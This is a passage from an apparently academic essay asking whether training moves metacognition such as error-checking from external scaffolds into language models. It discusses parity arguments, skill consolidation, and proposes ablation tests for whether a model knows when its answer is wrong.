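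A chain of thought passes this test easily because it serves as working memory, but so does the draft that a scaffold saves and pastes into the next prompt. If both count as part of the thinker, the model and its scaffold were already one extended thinker, and training moved nothing across its boundary. If neither counts, the reflection still happens outside the model after training. Metacognition moved into the model only if the chain counts and the saved draft does not.

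There are reasons to draw the line there, though it is a matter of degree. The same parameters write and read the chain, the chain is always available, and usually nothing else edits it. A scaffold, by contrast, can drop part of a draft or pass it to a different critic. Tsui's chat models treated their own text differently from a user's, which also supports the line, but his reasoning models mostly did not. And a program can write into the chain, as Qian and colleagues' reminders show.

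Some critics of the parity argument run its test in reverse. They say that if looking something up in a notebook isn't remembering, moving the notebook inside the skull wouldn't make it so. Which version seems right to a person may depend on where they already believe minds end. Other critics object that human memory has characteristic patterns of learning and forgetting that a notebook lacks.

Gertler, another critic, separates the claim that outside equipment, such as a calculator someone always carries, can be part of a person's processing from the more contentious claim that a person's beliefs can lie outside the brain. Likewise, a chain can be part of how a model corrects 68 to 78, but it doesn't follow that the sentence "that's wrong" expresses something the model believes. Using a probe, Boppana and colleagues found chains in which the written doubt didn't match the model's expected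 answer.

### When checking disappears into skill

Consolidation is the hardest case for the idea that metacognition moves into the model, because in a method like Experiential Reinforcement Learning, monitoring shapes the training data, but the model may not do any monitoring when it answers.

Human skills seem to develop in a similar way. Learner drivers think through each gear change until, with practice, they no longer need to. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) extends this account to metacognition itself. Learners start with explicit instructions for monitoring and controlling their own thinking, and practice turns these into automatic "if–then" routines. Someone who at first has to remember to check whether their attention has wandered may eventually notice and return to the task without a deliberate check. Conway-Smith still counts this as metacognition, in a fast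 and implicit form.

Training can automate a skill or the monitoring that catches mistakes in it. A typist who stops hitting the wrong key has automated the skill, while one who still hits it occasionally but corrects it without thinking has automated the monitoring. Consolidation is closer to the first case because it rewards the model for producing the right answer straight away, so a consolidated model has not necessarily kept its metacognition in automatic form. The pen model learns that 26 × 3 is 78, but nothing in that training example teaches it to notice that 68 is wrong.

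Conway-Smith also argues that a skill, unlike a rigid habit, is flexible across new situations. By that standard, the losses that Kim and colleagues and Tsilivis and colleagues found on unfamiliar problems suggest that some consolidated models have acquired habits. The better transfer in Ge and colleagues' programming experiments is more encouraging, though better programs alone don't show that the model is checking them.

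His definition of metacognitive control is stricter than most, covering only regulation aimed at a mental state for its own sake, such as calming an emotion or steadying attention. Checking a multiplication to get the right number of pens would be ordinary cognitive control, whether a scaffold, a chain of thought or a person did it. Little of what a maths-trained reasoning model does would then count as metacognition. Nelson and Narens's definition has no such requirement and suits these systems better, because a researcher can test whether a model meets it without knowing the model's goals.

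### What would it take to know that an answer is wrong?

The claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" can mean several things. Researchers could test each one with an ablation, which removes or replaces one component to see what changes.

| What does the knowing | What has to be true | A useful ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parameters | Activations separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, and the output depends on them | Suppress that signal and see whether corrections and withdrawals become less accurate |
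| The parameters and the chain | Written doubts follow errors more often than correct steps, and change what comes next | Replace each check with neutral text of the same length and let the model continue |
| The model and its scaffold | Together they keep right answers and fix or withdraw wrong ones | Trigger the scaffold's checks equally often but at random moments, or swap in a different critic |

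These tests can give different results. On an unanswerable question, Qwen3-8B may fail the middle test because its doubt doesn't change what it does, while the same model with an outside monitor passes the last one. A user who sees only the combined system could reasonably say that it knows when to refuse, but that would be a poor guide to how the model behaves without the monitor.

Testing whether control has moved requires running the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without the scaffold, and giving every version the same number of tokens. If the model had learned to do most of what the scaffold does, the scaffold might add 10 points before training and 2 afterwards, while the model alone gains 8. If the scaffold still adds 10 points afterwards, training has improved something else. Qu and colleagues' results with QED-Nano look more like the second case, although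 they trained the model to work with a scaffold.

Consolidation needs a separate test because there is no written check to remove. A researcher could plant an error such as 26 × 3 = 68 at the start of a consolidated model's answer and measure how often it recovers, then repeat the test with kinds of errors that never appeared in training. A model that had only learned the right answers should do well on the first test and badly on the second. A model that had automated its monitoring should catch both kinds of error and leave correct openings unchanged.
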